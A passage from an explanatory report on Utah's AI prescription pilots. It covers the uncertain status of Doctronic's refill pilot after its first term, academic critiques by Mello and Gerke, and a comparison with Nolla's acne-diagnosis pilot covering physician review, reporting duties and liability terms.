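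The first term therefore ended around 24 October 2026. As of early December, neither the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy nor Doctronic appears to have announced an extension or said whether any medication group had reached Phase 2. The Office says only that continuing past October is a decision it has to make, "rather than an automatic renewal". Its FAQ still listed Doctronic among the refill pilots in late October, but this does not show that the Office granted an extension.

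The Office had to decide on any extension before the term expired. Without one, the AI lost its permission to renew prescriptions, and the contract required Doctronic to give the state a final report by about 23 November covering any harm to users, lawsuits and complaints. The Office's annual report to the Legislature, due before 30 November, should show whether the pilot was extended, because it has to cover the contracts in place.

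This is a poor way for the public to learn what happened to the first pilot of its kind. Patients who rely on the service for blood pressure pills need to know whether it can still renew their prescriptions. A one-line notice on the Office's website would be enough.

### Mello's and Gerke's assessments

In a March 2026 commentary in JAMA Health Forum, Michelle Mello criticizes the pilot but accepts that it addresses a real problem. In the opening of the commentary, which Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, reproduces, she writes that many patients struggle to see a physician for a renewal, and that those who ask by email add unpaid work to a physician's day. She concludes that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand".

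Her criticism about the lack of plans for independent evaluation and publication is weaker now. The state had promised in January to share findings publicly, and it has since published a summary and started an outside evaluation. But the contract does not require Doctronic to publish anything, so she was right that the public had no guarantee of publication.

Mello also warned that patients could lose a reason to see a doctor. Physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, according to Stanford Law School's summary of the commentary. A patient who comes in about blood pressure pills might also get an overdue cancer screening. Doctronic's contract limits the number of refills before a patient must see a clinician, so these visits should become rarer but not disappear.

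Her warning about "scope creep" now looks justified. TechTarget reports her concern that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it first received. Oskowitz's plan to tune the system is a small example. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that he hopes to add more drugs, including injectable ones.

Sara Gerke, I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard and Ravi Parikh of Emory assessed the refill pilot in the New England Journal of Medicine and wrote that it could pave the way for "autonomous initial prescribing", in a passage excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. Gerke discussed the pilot in the journal's *NEJM Interview* in April 2026, less than six months before Nolla's pilot began.

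They also doubted that easier renewals would do much about patients not taking their medicines. Gerke and her co-authors noted in the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign article that people stop for many other reasons, including side effects, cost and complicated instructions. Pavelle's own estimate partly supports them. He attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and he includes patients who cannot afford the drug, whom a faster renewal won't help. Even so, the problem is so large that solving a small part of it could be very valuable.

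The published summaries of their article overstate the AI's independence when they describe it as working without human oversight of individual decisions after the first 250 cases. Under the contract, physicians would still check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, although only after the AI had sent it.

Gerke argues more broadly that the pilot's future depends on the FDA, which could choose not to intervene. In July, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the agency had signaled it planned no action, which makes a sudden shutdown less likely.

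### Doctronic and Nolla compared

| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew an existing prescription for one of about 190 drugs | Diagnose acne and choose a first treatment from a short list of topical medicines |
| Main risk | A change in health that makes a familiar drug dangerous | A wrong diagnosis, usually followed by a fairly harmless cream |
| Reviewers per case at first | One physician, and a second if the first holds the case back | Two physicians, working independently |
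| Conditions for advancing | 250 prescriptions in each medication group and the Office's approval, with no published pass mark for agreement | At least 95% agreement, no missed hard stops, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval |
| Later review | Every case for the next 1,000 patients, then 5% to 10% a month | Every case up to about 500 patients, then at least 10% a month, plus every escalation or side effect |
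| Medical Licensing Board | Learned of the pilot after launch | Members took part in the review before approval |

Nolla's pilot most directly addresses the Board's complaint about consultation. It also has a numerical standard for agreement, which Doctronic's contract lacked. Nolla has 24 hours to report an adverse outcome. Doctronic must also report adverse outcomes it learns of, but its contract sets no deadline for reporting each one.

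Liability terms have improved too. In May, the Office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any responsibility for malpractice and capped many claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for refills in the pilot. Nolla's contract bars such disclaimers from the outset, so the state seems to have learned from the earlier case.

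However, Nolla's safeguards are weaker than Doctronic's current ones in two respects. Nolla's first stage counts 100 patients across all medicines, much like the rule the state has since replaced for Doctronic. If the AI prescribes azelaic acid to 5% of patients, physicians will have checked only about five of those prescriptions before Stage 2. This is a smaller problem for Nolla because acne creams differ much less in risk than Doctronic's drugs do, but the state could still require a minimum number of cases for each medicine.

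Doctronic can also check what patients tell it against Surescripts pharmacy records, which may list a drug the patient forgot to mention, and against the pill bottle, which shows that a clinician once prescribed the medicine. A new acne patient has no such bottle, and neither Nolla nor the Office has described an equivalent check on the questionnaire. A pharmacy record could show, for example, that an applicant takes mesalamine, a common treatment for ulcerative colitis, and so should not receive clindamycin.

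The American College of Physicians' objection to relying on agreement rates also applies to Nolla, perhaps more strongly. When Doctronic's physicians disagreed with the AI, they usually wanted information that somebody could then obtain, such as a laboratory result. If Nolla's physicians and its AI both mistake rosacea for acne, they will agree, and nobody will ask for more information.
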